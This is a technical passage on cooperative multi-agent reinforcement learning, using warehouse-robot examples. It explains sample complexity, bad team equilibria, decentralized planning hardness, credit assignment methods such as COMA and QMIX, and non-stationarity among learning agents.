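The bound is still very large for a realistic warehouse. With 100-step episodes, 1,000 states and $\varepsilon = 1$, it comes to $5 \times 10^{13}$ episodes before constants and logarithms. The number of states $S$ also grows exponentially with team size, so the bound does too. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can be arranged in about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ways, even ignoring shelves and orders.

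Wang and colleagues (2023) and Cui, Zhang and Du, in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagents in a Large State Space* (2023), address this with function approximation. Each agent estimates the value of its own actions, averaged over what the others do, as a weighted sum of $d$ known features, such as the distance to the nearest order. It learns $d$ weights per step instead of an entry for every state.

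V-learning runs a separate no-regret algorithm for each state, which no longer works because the team may never visit the same state twice. Both papers use policy replay instead. The agents store their past joint policies, and in each round they run a random mixture of these policies to collect fresh data. They need fresh data because old data reflects what the other agents used to do. They then learn new values and policies backwards from the last step of the episode.

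The data both methods need grows polynomially with n. Cui and colleagues' method needs about $n^4 H^{10} d^4/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, and Wang and colleagues' method needs about $n^2 H^6 d^4 A^5/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes 16 times as much data with the first method and four times as much with the second, but the second method's $A^5$ factor is 3,125 for robots with five moves. *Refined Sample Complexity for Markov Games with Independent Linear Function Approximation* (Dai, Cui and Du, 2024) gives a method that achieves the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate with only a logarithmic dependence on $A$.

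These results require that weighted sums of the features can represent each agent's values against a range of policies that the others might follow. Wang and colleagues show that only games with few states that matter meet this requirement for every possible policy, so they impose it only for a restricted set of policies. Neural networks aren't guaranteed to meet it. Independent PPO uses them and still performs well, which Cui and colleagues find surprising because an agent's estimates of its own actions' values don't reflect changes in the other agents' policies.

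Work from 2026 extends the theory to robust learning, which judges a policy by its worst return over all environments close to the simulator, such as one with a more slippery floor. Yue Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proves a bound that depends on the largest single action set, not the product of action counts, though the data required grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) also removes the product, for large or infinite state spaces.

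### Equilibria that are bad for the team

These guarantees don't ensure that the team performs well. In a team with a shared reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium, but many equilibria are much worse. For example, the robots at the crossing are in equilibrium when they toss separate coins, but they get half the best reward.

The number of suboptimal equilibria grows with team size. *Towards Global Optimality in Cooperative MARL with the Transformation And Distillation Framework* (2022) considers two agents with five actions each and a random shared reward for each of the 25 combinations. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if neither agent can improve on it alone, so it must have the highest reward among the nine in its row and column. Each combination has a 1 in 9 chance of this, which gives about 2.8 equilibria on average. By the same argument, ten agents with five actions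 each have an average of $5^{10}/41$, or about 238,000, equilibria, and usually only one of them is the best outcome.

In extreme cases, finding the best joint action can require searching all of them. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) includes a game with four agents and nine actions each, which makes 6,561 joint actions. The team's reward is 50 if agent 1 plays action 1, agent 2 plays action 2 and so on, and −50 otherwise. In 32 of the other joint actions, a single agent could reach the optimum by switching its own action. The remaining 6,528 are all Nash equilibria with the worst possible reward, because no agent can improve the reward by switching alone.

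Random play is also almost an equilibrium. If all four agents choose uniformly at random, one agent that switches to its correct action raises the team's expected reward by only 0.12, although the best joint action is worth 100 more. An algorithm could therefore find an $\varepsilon$-approximate CCE with a small $\varepsilon$ and still lose almost every time.

A better learning rule would not help here, because until the team plays the winning combination, every attempt returns −50 and rules out only one possibility. A search without repeats takes 3,281 attempts on average. In the same kind of game, ten robots with five moves each would need about 4.9 million.

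Most tasks give more clues than this about which joint actions are good. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that if the reward depends on only one agent's action, searching that agent's actions separately finds the best reward sooner. But partial clues can mislead. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that VDN and QMIX settled on inferior joint actions in one-step games where the reward drops sharply if any agent misses its part. An agent that plays its part is usually penalized while the others are still exploring. Versions that explored more optimistically found the best joint action.

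Under a stronger assumption, *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) proves that its method reaches a near-optimal team policy in a number of iterations that doesn't depend on n. The proof assumes gradient domination, $J^* - J(\theta) \le \kappa \lVert \nabla J(\theta) \rVert$, where $J(\theta)$ is the team's return with policy parameters $\theta$ and $J^*$ is the best possible return. The gradient can therefore be zero only at an optimum. In the four-agent game, random play earns far less than the best possible return but its gradient is tiny, so $\kappa$ would have to be large, and it would grow exponentially with the number of agents. In games like this, the number of iterations still depends on n through $\kappa$.

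### Planning with partial views

V-learning and its successors assume that every agent sees the full state, whereas the robots with three-by-three views see only part of it. Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is hard even for a planner that knows the rules of the environment exactly.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem is NEXP-complete for two or more agents and a finite number of steps. NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time) is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in time that grows at most exponentially with the length of the problem's description. A NEXP-complete problem is in this class and at least as hard as every other problem in it.

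It follows that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This is proven, whereas the corresponding claim for NP-complete problems depends on P and NP being different. Solving the hardest cases probably takes doubly exponential time. For a problem of size 10, exponential growth means $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ steps, and doubly exponential growth means $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 digits. A single agent with partial views faces a PSPACE-complete problem, which known algorithms solve in exponential time.

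Their proof turns a tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. The puzzle is to decide whether given types of tile can cover a huge square grid under rules about which types may be adjacent. In the task, the environment picks two cells at random and shows each agent only one of them. Each agent names a tile for its cell, and the team loses a point if the two answers break a rule. If the cells are the same, for instance, the tiles must match. An agent doesn't know its partner's cell, so its answer must work for every cell its partner might have. The team can avoid all losses only if both agents follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid. A single controller that saw both cells would only need two tiles that fit each other.

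The difficulty therefore jumps with the second agent, more because the agents have separate information than because the team is larger. This is a worst-case result. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem is only NP-complete if the agents' observations together reveal the state and no agent's actions affect what another observes or where it goes. Robots that work in separate aisles and share only a reward come close to meeting these conditions. When the conditions hold, each agent can act on its current situation alone, so a joint policy is short enough to write down and check.

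## How a shared reward hides each agent's contribution

Forty warehouse robots share a reward of 1 for every parcel the team delivers. Robot 3 tries a new route, and the team delivers more parcels than usual that shift. The new route may be the reason, but the other thirty-nine robots were also trying new actions. Credit assignment is the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. It would be a problem even if every robot could see the whole floor.

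### Other robots as noise

Suppose a robot is choosing between two aisles, and the better one adds one parcel to the team's total for the shift. The output of every other robot varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 2 parcels, because those robots are exploring too. If these variations are independent, their variances add up, so the others together produce noise with a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{n-1}$ parcels. The robot's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

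$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n-1}},$$

which falls roughly as one over the square root of n. The last column below gives the number of shifts the robot must spend in each aisle before the standard error of the comparison drops to half a parcel:

| Robots | Effect of the better aisle | Noise from the others | Signal-to-noise ratio | Shifts per aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 100 | 1 | 19.9 | 0.05 | 3,168 |

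Dividing the team's reward by n wouldn't help, since it shrinks the signal and the noise equally. All hundred robots can run their comparisons during the same shifts if they pick their aisles independently, so the team needs about 99 times as much data in total, rather than for each robot.

This is consistent with the proof by Peshkin and colleagues that independent learners follow the team's gradient, because that proof is about the average gradient, and noise affects how far a single estimate strays from the average. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* splits the variance of one agent's gradient estimate in the same way, into a part from its own exploration and $n-1$ parts from the other agents. In a one-step congestion game where the exact gradient is known, the variance rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents. The variance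 grew 640-fold while the number of agents grew 300-fold, so it grew slightly faster than $n$.

### Splitting the team's advantage

The advantage of a joint action is how much better it is than the policy's average, $A(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - V(s)$. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, prove that it always splits into one term per agent:

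$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} A^i(s;\, a_1,\dots,a_{i-1};\, a_i).$$

The term for agent $i$ is the change in expected return when its action becomes known, given the actions of agents 1 to $i-1$ and while the remaining agents still choose at random. The terms add up because each one starts from the expected return where the previous one ended. This holds without any assumption about the reward.

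The two robots at a crossing earn 1 if exactly one of them goes. If both toss coins to decide, the expected reward is 0.5. In one possible outcome, robot 1 goes and robot 2 waits. Learning that robot 1 goes leaves the expected reward at 0.5, so robot 1's term is 0. Also learning that robot 2 waits raises it to 1, so robot 2's term is 0.5. If we count robot 2 first, robot 1 gets all the credit. The total is the same in either order, but the shares aren't, so the lemma doesn't identify any agent's "true" contribution. It is mainly used in methods that update agents one after another.

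Kuba and colleagues use the lemma to compare two ways of estimating agent $i$'s gradient. Independent learning uses a critic that depends on the agent's own action and averages over everyone else's. The centralised version uses a critic that depends on the whole joint action. Both give the right gradient on average, but the centralised estimate has a higher variance, by at most

$$(n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

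$B_i$ limits how strongly one sampled action can move agent $i$'s policy, and $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage that any single agent's action can have. The upper bound is proportional to $n-1$, so the extra variance can grow linearly with the number of agents but need not.

The result seems to conflict with the intuition in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) that a centralised critic reduces variance because it takes the other agents' actions into account, but the two arguments apply to different stages. While a critic is still learning, the others' actions help explain the returns it is trained on. Kuba and colleagues assume that both critics are already exact. An exact independent critic averages over the others' actions, whereas an exact joint critic depends on them, so their variation enters every gradient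 estimate.

### Counterfactual baselines

Difference rewards, an older remedy, compare the team's reward with what it would have been if agent $i$ had taken some default action $c_i$:

$$D_i = r(s,\mathbf{a}) - r(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, c_i)).$$

Here $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions. Because these are the same in both terms, much of the noise they add cancels. But the designer needs a simulator that can rerun each step once per agent. The designer also has to choose the default action, and standing still, for example, may be the worst action for a robot in a narrow aisle.

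Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, replace the simulator with a learned centralised critic and the default action with the agent's own average behaviour. Their method, COMA, uses the advantage

$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid h_i)\, Q(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i}, a_i')).$$

Suppose robot 3 goes forward or waits with equal probability, and the critic predicts 10 parcels if it goes and 6 if it waits. The baseline is the average of these predictions, 8, so going forward has an advantage of 2. If the other robots deliver 20 extra parcels whatever robot 3 does, the predictions become 30 and 26, the baseline becomes 28, and the advantage is still 2. The baseline doesn't depend on the action robot 3 chose, so subtracting it leaves the average gradient unchanged.

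A critic with one output for every joint action would quickly become too large to train as n grows. COMA's critic instead takes the other robots' actions as inputs and has five outputs, one for each move of the robot being evaluated. Its input grows linearly with n.

Kuba and colleagues show that with this baseline the bound on the extra variance becomes $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, where $\epsilon_i$ is the largest advantage of agent $i$'s own actions. The bound no longer depends on the number of agents. This again assumes an exact critic, and learning one gets harder as the team grows. *COSAC* (2026), which studies teams whose members act in sequence, such as pipelines of language models, points out that the critic has to represent a function over exponentially many joint actions. *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient* argues that the noise still grows with n under counterfactual baselines,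 because these methods extract their signals from the shared return. But it doesn't measure COMA's variance in its congestion game, so it doesn't settle how much of the benefit remains with a learned critic.

COMA's baseline isn't the best possible one either. Kuba and colleagues derive the baseline with the lowest variance:

$$b^*(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i}) = \frac{\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \lVert g(a_i)\rVert^2\, Q(s,\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i)}{\sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i)\, \lVert g(a_i)\rVert^2}, \qquad g(a_i) = \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i).$$

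The optimal baseline weights each action by the squared size of its gradient as well as its probability, which gives rare actions more influence. In one worked example, an agent picks among three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 and values 2, 1 and 100. COMA's baseline is 11.7 and the optimal baseline is about 43.7. Using the optimal baseline reduces the variance from 1,015 to 673.

Computing the baseline exactly means finding the size of a gradient with around 10,000 components for every action. The practical version uses only the gradient with respect to the network's final outputs, which has about ten components. It still needs a critic for joint actions, which rules out the advantage estimator that PPO normally uses. Adding the baseline to multi-agent PPO raised the win rate on one StarCraft map from zero to 90%, and with 27 agents it cut the variation in gradient size by 40%.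 To keep the comparison fair, the PPO without the baseline also ran without its usual estimator, so the gain over standard PPO may be smaller.

### When every agent has to be right

In the aisle example, contributions add up, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls only as one over the square root of n. It can fall much faster when the reward depends on everyone at once. Lowe and colleagues analyse n agents that each choose action 1 or action 0 with probability 0.5. In their proof, the reward is

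$$R(a_1,\dots,a_n) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_1 = a_2 = \dots = a_n = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

(The proposition itself is worded for a reward that any unanimous choice earns. With that reward and 50-50 policies, the true gradient is zero, so no direction counts as right.)

The gradient estimate for agent $i$ from one sample is $R \cdot (2a_i - 1)$. If any agent picks 0, the reward is 0, so every agent's estimate is 0 and the team learns nothing from that sample. If all of them pick 1, every agent's estimate correctly points towards action 1. This happens with probability $0.5^n$, which is 1 in 4 for two agents, 1 in 1,024 for ten, and about $8 \times 10^{-31}$ for a hundred.

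The variance of the gradient falls as the number of agents grows, because nearly all the estimates are zero. But the signal falls faster than the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 0.58 with two agents to 0.03 with ten. Low variance alone therefore doesn't show that credit assignment is working.

COMA would help only a little. Even with a perfect critic, an agent gets a non-zero advantage only when all the others have picked 1. With ten agents, this happens for at least one of them in 11 out of 1,024 samples, or about 1 in 93. The critic also can't become accurate until the team has found the reward by chance, so the team faces the same search problem as in the four-agent game with one winning combination.

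### Value decomposition

Instead of subtracting a baseline, value decomposition builds the team's value from one value per agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, use the simplest combination, a sum:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(h_i, a_i).$$

Their method, VDN, runs Q-learning on the sum with the shared reward, and the error adjusts every agent's network. $Q_i$ depends only on agent $i$'s history, so it can learn to predict only the rewards that this history helps predict. The other agents' terms can account for the rest, whereas an independent learner has to predict the whole team's reward by itself. In Fetch, a game where two agents pick up items and carry them home for a shared reward, each agent's learned value mostly rose before its own pick-ups and deliveries, although the reward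 did not indicate which agent had earned it.

The sum is largest when every term is largest, so each robot can choose its action by maximising its own value.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, name the property that makes this work individual-global-max (IGM): the best joint action is the combination of each agent's best individual action,

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \left(\arg\max_{a_1} Q_1(h_1,a_1),\ \dots,\ \arg\max_{a_n} Q_n(h_n,a_n)\right).$$

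A sum always satisfies IGM, but so do many other combinations. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2018), in *QMIX*, allow any mixing in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

In practice, a second network generates the weights that combine the agents' values, and taking the absolute value of each weight keeps it from being negative (*QR-MIX*, 2020).

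Rashid and colleagues show the benefit with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the agents play next. One always gives a reward of 7. The other gives 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. When every combination of actions is equally common in the training data, the best-fitting sum of the agents' values is only 6.5 for (B, B), so VDN chooses the game that gives 7. QMIX can represent the rewards exactly and gets the 8.

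Monotonic mixing has a limit too. Son and colleagues use a one-step game in which two agents each choose from three actions:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 does better with A than with B if agent 2 plays A, but better with B if agent 2 plays B. Monotonic mixing needs a single ranking of agent 1's actions that holds whatever agent 2 does, and no such ranking exists here. Yet the task satisfies IGM, since both agents could give A the highest individual value. The best-fitting sum puts (A, A) at −6.2 and (B, B) at −3.6, so VDN avoids (A, A) and misses the payoff of 8. QMIX also missed it in their test.

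Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns an unrestricted joint value alongside the individual ones. It requires the sum of the individual values, plus a correction that doesn't depend on the actions, to equal the joint value at the best joint action and to be at least as large as the joint value everywhere else. They argue that any individual values satisfying IGM meet this requirement after a suitable rescaling, so QTRAN isn't limited to sums or monotonic mixing. It found the reward of 8. However, its joint network has to be accurate at the best joint action, which the team seldom plays during training.

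IGM can fail when agents have partial views. Suppose robot 3 should give way only if robot 5, which it can't see, is carrying an urgent parcel. Robot 3's best action then depends on robot 5's history, so no value based on robot 3's history alone can be right in both cases. More flexible mixing can't fix this, because robot 5 would have to communicate what it is carrying.

### Lazy agents

A lazy agent does nothing useful because its early attempts lowered the team's reward. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of a soccer team in which one player has become the better scorer. When the weaker player shoots, the team usually does worse, so that player learns to stop shooting.

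Suppose robot 1 in the warehouse already delivers 10 parcels a shift. Robot 2 is still clumsy, so when it leaves its parking space, it delivers one parcel but gets in the way, and robot 1 delivers three fewer. The team's total falls from 10 to 8, so robot 2 learns to stay parked, even if two well-trained robots could deliver 16.

Better credit assignment wouldn't necessarily help here. Robot 2's difference reward, measured against staying parked, is −2, which accurately measures its current contribution. But that contribution would become positive only after practice, and practising lowers the reward.

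Sunehag and colleagues saw this failure when a single centralised learner controlled both agents, and also with VDN in a version of Fetch where a single corridor forces the agents to take turns. Sharing weights between the agents fixed it there, since whatever one agent learns, the other can do too. But sharing weights caused trouble in another of their games, where the same apple is worth 10 points if one player eats it and 1 if the other does, because one network had to fit values on very different scales.

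An idle robot isn't lazy in this sense if its resting helps the team, as it did in Aina and Ha's tunnel.

### Tests with larger teams

Early tests involved too few agents to show much about large teams. Sunehag and colleagues used two agents in every experiment and left larger teams to future work, and Kuba and colleagues tested at most 27.

Formanek, Mahjoub and colleagues (2025) tested their method, *Oryx*, with up to 50 agents. It learns offline, from recorded data with no new trials, and uses a counterfactual baseline specifically to remove the factor $n-1$. It matched or beat the best earlier results on more than 80% of 65 datasets and kept its lead in the larger teams. But it also chooses the agents' actions in sequence, remembers long histories and restricts the policy to behaviour found in the data. In a two-agent maze, removing any one of these three features made it do much worse.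 The researchers didn't test it without the baseline, so the baseline's contribution is unknown.

*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient* reports the largest test, with up to 1,500 agents. To get around the shared reward, it adds information from an engineering model. In its cloud-scheduling task, agents assign incoming jobs to servers, and a queueing model gives an ideal load for each server. Each agent's learning signal includes a term for whether its choice moved the servers it affects towards that ideal. Other agents' choices barely affect this term, and in the congestion game the variance of the equivalent term levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents onwards.

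All the methods did about equally well with two agents. These are the best training rewards for larger teams, where closer to zero is better:

| Agents | Guided method | MAPPO | Independent PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −11.0 | −21.6 | −23.0 |
| 10 | −9.7 | −29.4 | −28.7 |

MAPPO and independent PPO trained for 2.5 times as many episodes and failed to converge at much larger sizes. The guided method came within 10% of its final reward in fewer than ten episodes on average at every size. With 200 or more agents, it also slightly outperformed a heuristic that assigns every job with full knowledge of all the servers.

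The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, since the guided method also has knowledge that the others lack. The guided method still relies partly on the shared reward. With 100 agents or more, the guidance gets 90% of the weight and the ordinary gradient 10%. Scaling a gradient by 0.1 divides its variance by 100, so with the congestion game's figures the ordinary part would still contribute a variance of about 57 at 1,500 agents, and this would keep growing with n. The proof that the variance stays bounded relies on moving the weight almost entirely onto the guidance as the team grows. Guidance suits servers and power stations, for which good models exist. A warehouse operator would need a traffic model that reliably gives the right number of robots for each aisle.

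## Why learning agents make each other's environment unstable

The noise that other robots add to a shared reward averages out over enough shifts if their behavior stays the same. During training their behavior changes, so independent learners face a non-stationary environment. By the time a robot has enough data to judge a move, its teammates may be behaving differently from when the data was collected.

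### The others' policies inside the transition

The rules of the warehouse, $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, stay the same throughout training. Robot $i$, however, controls only its own move. The transition it experiences is an average over what everyone else might do:

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s,(a_i,\mathbf{a}_{-i}),s').$$

Here $\pi_{-i}$ is the product of the other $n-1$ policies. The robot's expected reward is an average with the same weights. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues write the Q-learning equation in this form in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They point out that, when agents see the full state, $\pi_{-i}$ is the only part of the equation that changes.

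Suppose robot 5 enters a crossing 20% of the times that robot 3 tries to enter it, so robot 3 finds the way clear 80% of the time. If robot 5's next update raises its rate to 60%, the way is clear only 40% of the time, although the floor, the state and robot 3's move are the same. An agent's expected return can therefore change even when its own policy does not, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes.

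### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots face each other at opposite ends of a narrow corridor, and each either goes or waits. The team earns 1 if exactly one goes, 0 if both wait, and −1 if both go and jam. If robot 2 goes with probability $q$, robot 1's expected reward is $1-2q$ for going and $q$ for waiting, so going is better when $q$ is below one third.

Both robots start by going 20% of the time, and an update can shift that probability by up to 0.4:

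| Probability of going | Value of going | Value of waiting | Team's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 for both | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 |

At first, going looks better to each robot, so both raise their probability of going to 0.6. Waiting is then better, so both return to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. Either robot's first update alone would have raised the team's reward to 0.44, but the two updates together lowered it.

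*Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a similar cycle in rock-paper-scissors. If one player favors paper, the other learns to play scissors, and the first then learns to beat scissors. These players have opposite interests, but the robots in the corridor undo each other's progress even though they share a goal.

### Lost guarantees and stale experience

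The proof that Q-learning finds the best policy assumes fixed transition and reward probabilities. For independent learners, these probabilities change as the other agents learn, so the proof no longer applies. Foerster and colleagues note that independent Q-learning has still often worked in practice. An agent that learns without stored experience gradually replaces its old estimates, so it can follow teammates that change gradually.

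Experience replay, in which a deep Q-learner trains on random samples from a buffer of past transitions, makes this instability much harder to handle. If a robot works alone, a transition from last week is still a valid sample of how its environment behaves. In a team, that transition also depends on how the other robots acted last week, and their policies have since changed.

In the corridor, suppose robot 2 went 20% of the time while the first three quarters of robot 1's buffer was recorded, and 60% of the time after that. Across the buffer, robot 2 goes 30% of the time, so going looks worth 0.4 and waiting 0.3. Against the current robot 2, going is worth −0.2 and waiting 0.6. Robot 1 would therefore learn to go when it should wait, even though its records are accurate. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that even recent samples contain only the few actions the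 others happened to take, which barely represent their policies.

### Settling on a safe but poor choice

Learners can also stop moving too early. Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied one-step games in which two agents share a reward, including one of this form, here with a penalty of −30:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 10 | 0 | −30 |
| **Agent 1: B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
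| **Agent 1: C** | −30 | 0 | 10 |

While agent 2 still chooses at random, actions A and C are each worth −6.7 to agent 1 on average, and B is worth 0.7. The same averages apply to agent 2, so both agents drift towards B and earn 2 when they could earn 10. Exploration doesn't correct this, because if agent 2 plays B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, A is worth −1 to agent 1 and B is worth 1.8.

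Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, call this failure relative overgeneralisation. Agent 1 judges A by its average reward over all of agent 2's current moves, including those a competent agent 2 would drop. If agent 2 never played C, A would be the better choice whenever agent 2 played A more than one time in six. But an independent learner can't tell whether a reward of −30 came from its partner's exploration or from chance in the environment.

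### More learners, larger shifts

More agents mean more simultaneous updates, and small changes add up. Suppose each of the other robots used to make one predictable move in a given state, and after an update each departs from it 5% of the time. With two robots, the other one acts as before 95% of the time. With ten, all nine others do so only 63% of the time, and with forty, the figure is 14%. Robot 3 may face a mostly unfamiliar joint action even though no policy changed by more than 5%. (Changes in distant aisles hardly affect robot 3, so the damage depends on how many robots actually interact.)

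Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, switch the policies of $n$ agents from old to new one at a time. This lets them write the total shift in one agent's transitions exactly as a sum of $n$ terms, one from its own update and $n-1$ from the others'. In their StarCraft experiments, with the limit on each agent's update held fixed, the sum of the policy changes grew almost in proportion to the number of agents.

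### Critics that see every action

A critic that takes the whole joint action as input removes part of the problem. Given $\mathbf{a}$, the next state follows the fixed rule $T(s,\mathbf{a},s')$, whatever policies produced the action. Robot 1's critic would learn that going while robot 2 waits earns 1 and that going into robot 2 earns −1, and both would stay true even if robot 2's policy changed.

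A Q-value also covers later steps, though, and those depend on how the other agents will act, so the critic still has to track their policies. Even with a perfect joint critic, the two robots in the corridor act without seeing each other's choices, so each has to average over the other's behaviour and they can repeat the same cycle. The critic's input also grows with n, and Kuba and colleagues showed that the variance it adds to each agent's gradient can grow too.

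### Correcting old experience

The simplest remedy for stale experience is to use a short replay buffer or none, but this requires much more fresh data. Foerster and colleagues tested two ways to keep the buffer.

One is to weight each stored transition by how likely the others' actions are now, compared with when the agent stored it:

$$w = \frac{\pi_{-i}^{\text{now}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)}{\pi_{-i}^{\text{then}}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid s)}.$$

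When robot 2's probability of going rises from 0.2 to 0.6, a record of it waiting gets a weight of $0.4/0.8 = 0.5$ and a record of it going gets $0.6/0.2 = 3$. The weighted records have the right average. But with several teammates, $w$ is a product of such ratios. Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, give the variance of a product of ratios $\rho_j$ for agents that act independently:

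$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\prod_j \rho_j\Big) = \prod_j \left(1+\chi_j^2\right) - 1,$$

where $\chi_j^2$ is the variance of agent $j$'s own ratio. In this example, each $\chi_j^2$ is 1. One teammate therefore gives a variance of 1, and nine teammates that all changed in this way give $2^9 - 1 = 511$. A few records then dominate each batch. Capping the weights helps but biases the result. With partial views, the weights are only approximate anyway, because the others' histories depend on their policies too.

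The other approach keeps the old data unchanged and labels it. Foerster and colleagues add a "fingerprint" to each agent's input, a few numbers that indicate the age of a transition, such as the training iteration and the exploration rate at the time. The Q-function can then learn different values for different stages of the teammates' training. It only needs to handle the teammates in the buffer, but the label gives no information about what a new kind of teammate would do. Both methods made replay usable in their StarCraft tests.

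### Optimistic and lenient updates

In the game with the −30 penalty, agents would do better if they gave bad results less weight. An optimistic learner gives full weight to results above its current estimate and less to results below it. WQMIX, a 2020 variant of QMIX, applies a similar rule to the team's value (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026, *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

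Applied to one agent's own estimates, with a weight of 0.1 for disappointing results, the rule values A at

$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 + 0.1 \times (-30)}{1 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 5.8$$

against a random partner. B comes out at about 1.7, so both agents now leave the safe choice. Lenient learners do something similar but become less forgiving as training goes on, on the theory that early failures mostly reflect a partner's exploration.

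Optimism creates two new problems. C is also worth 5.8, so if one agent picks A and the other picks C, they lose 30, and optimism doesn't give them a convention for avoiding this. An optimistic learner also mistakes luck for coordination. An action that gives a reward of 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise loses 8 on average, but a learner that remembers only its best result would value it at 10.

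### Different learning speeds

If robot 2 learns much more slowly than robot 1, robot 1 faces an almost fixed partner and can find a good response before the partner changes. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning rules with several timescales among the recent remedies for decentralised teams. Aina and Ha's staged training in the tunnel is an extreme version, in which the earlier robots don't learn while a new one does.

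Giving each robot a different learning speed makes training slower as the team grows. If each of five robots learned ten times more slowly than the one before it, the last would learn 10,000 times more slowly than the first. Using only two speeds shortens training, but all the fast robots still change at once. The slow robots also shape the outcome, because the others adapt to whatever they happen to do.

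### Small policy steps

PPO limits each update through the ratio $\rho = \pi^{\text{new}}(a \mid s)/\pi^{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$. With a clipping range of $\epsilon$, moving the ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ brings no further gain in the objective. Smaller steps give teammates time to adjust. In the corridor, a step of 0.05 raises each robot's probability of going from 0.2 to 0.25 and the team's reward from 0.28 to 0.31. But if the robots keep making the same updates, they stall when each goes about a third of the time, where the reward is 0.33. One can learn to go and the other to wait only if something distinguishes them.

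Sun and colleagues show that the limit should shrink as the number of agents, n, grows. If the ratios of an agent's new to old action probabilities stay between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$, its policy moves by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in its action probabilities. The team's joint policy then moves by at most $n\epsilon$. To keep that bound at 0.5, five agents can use a clipping range of 0.1, but 27 agents need about 0.019.

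Their theorem bounds the change in each agent's return from below:

$$J(\tilde{\pi}_k) - J(\pi_k) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{n} U_j - \frac{2n\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

$U_j$ is the predicted gain from agent $j$'s update on the current data, $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage, and $\alpha$ is the sum of all the policy changes. The predicted gains add up to at most $2\xi\alpha$, and with two agents and $\gamma = 0.9$, the penalty is 18 times that maximum, so the bound can't guarantee an improvement at the discount factors people normally use. It is more useful as an argument for controlling the team's total policy change.

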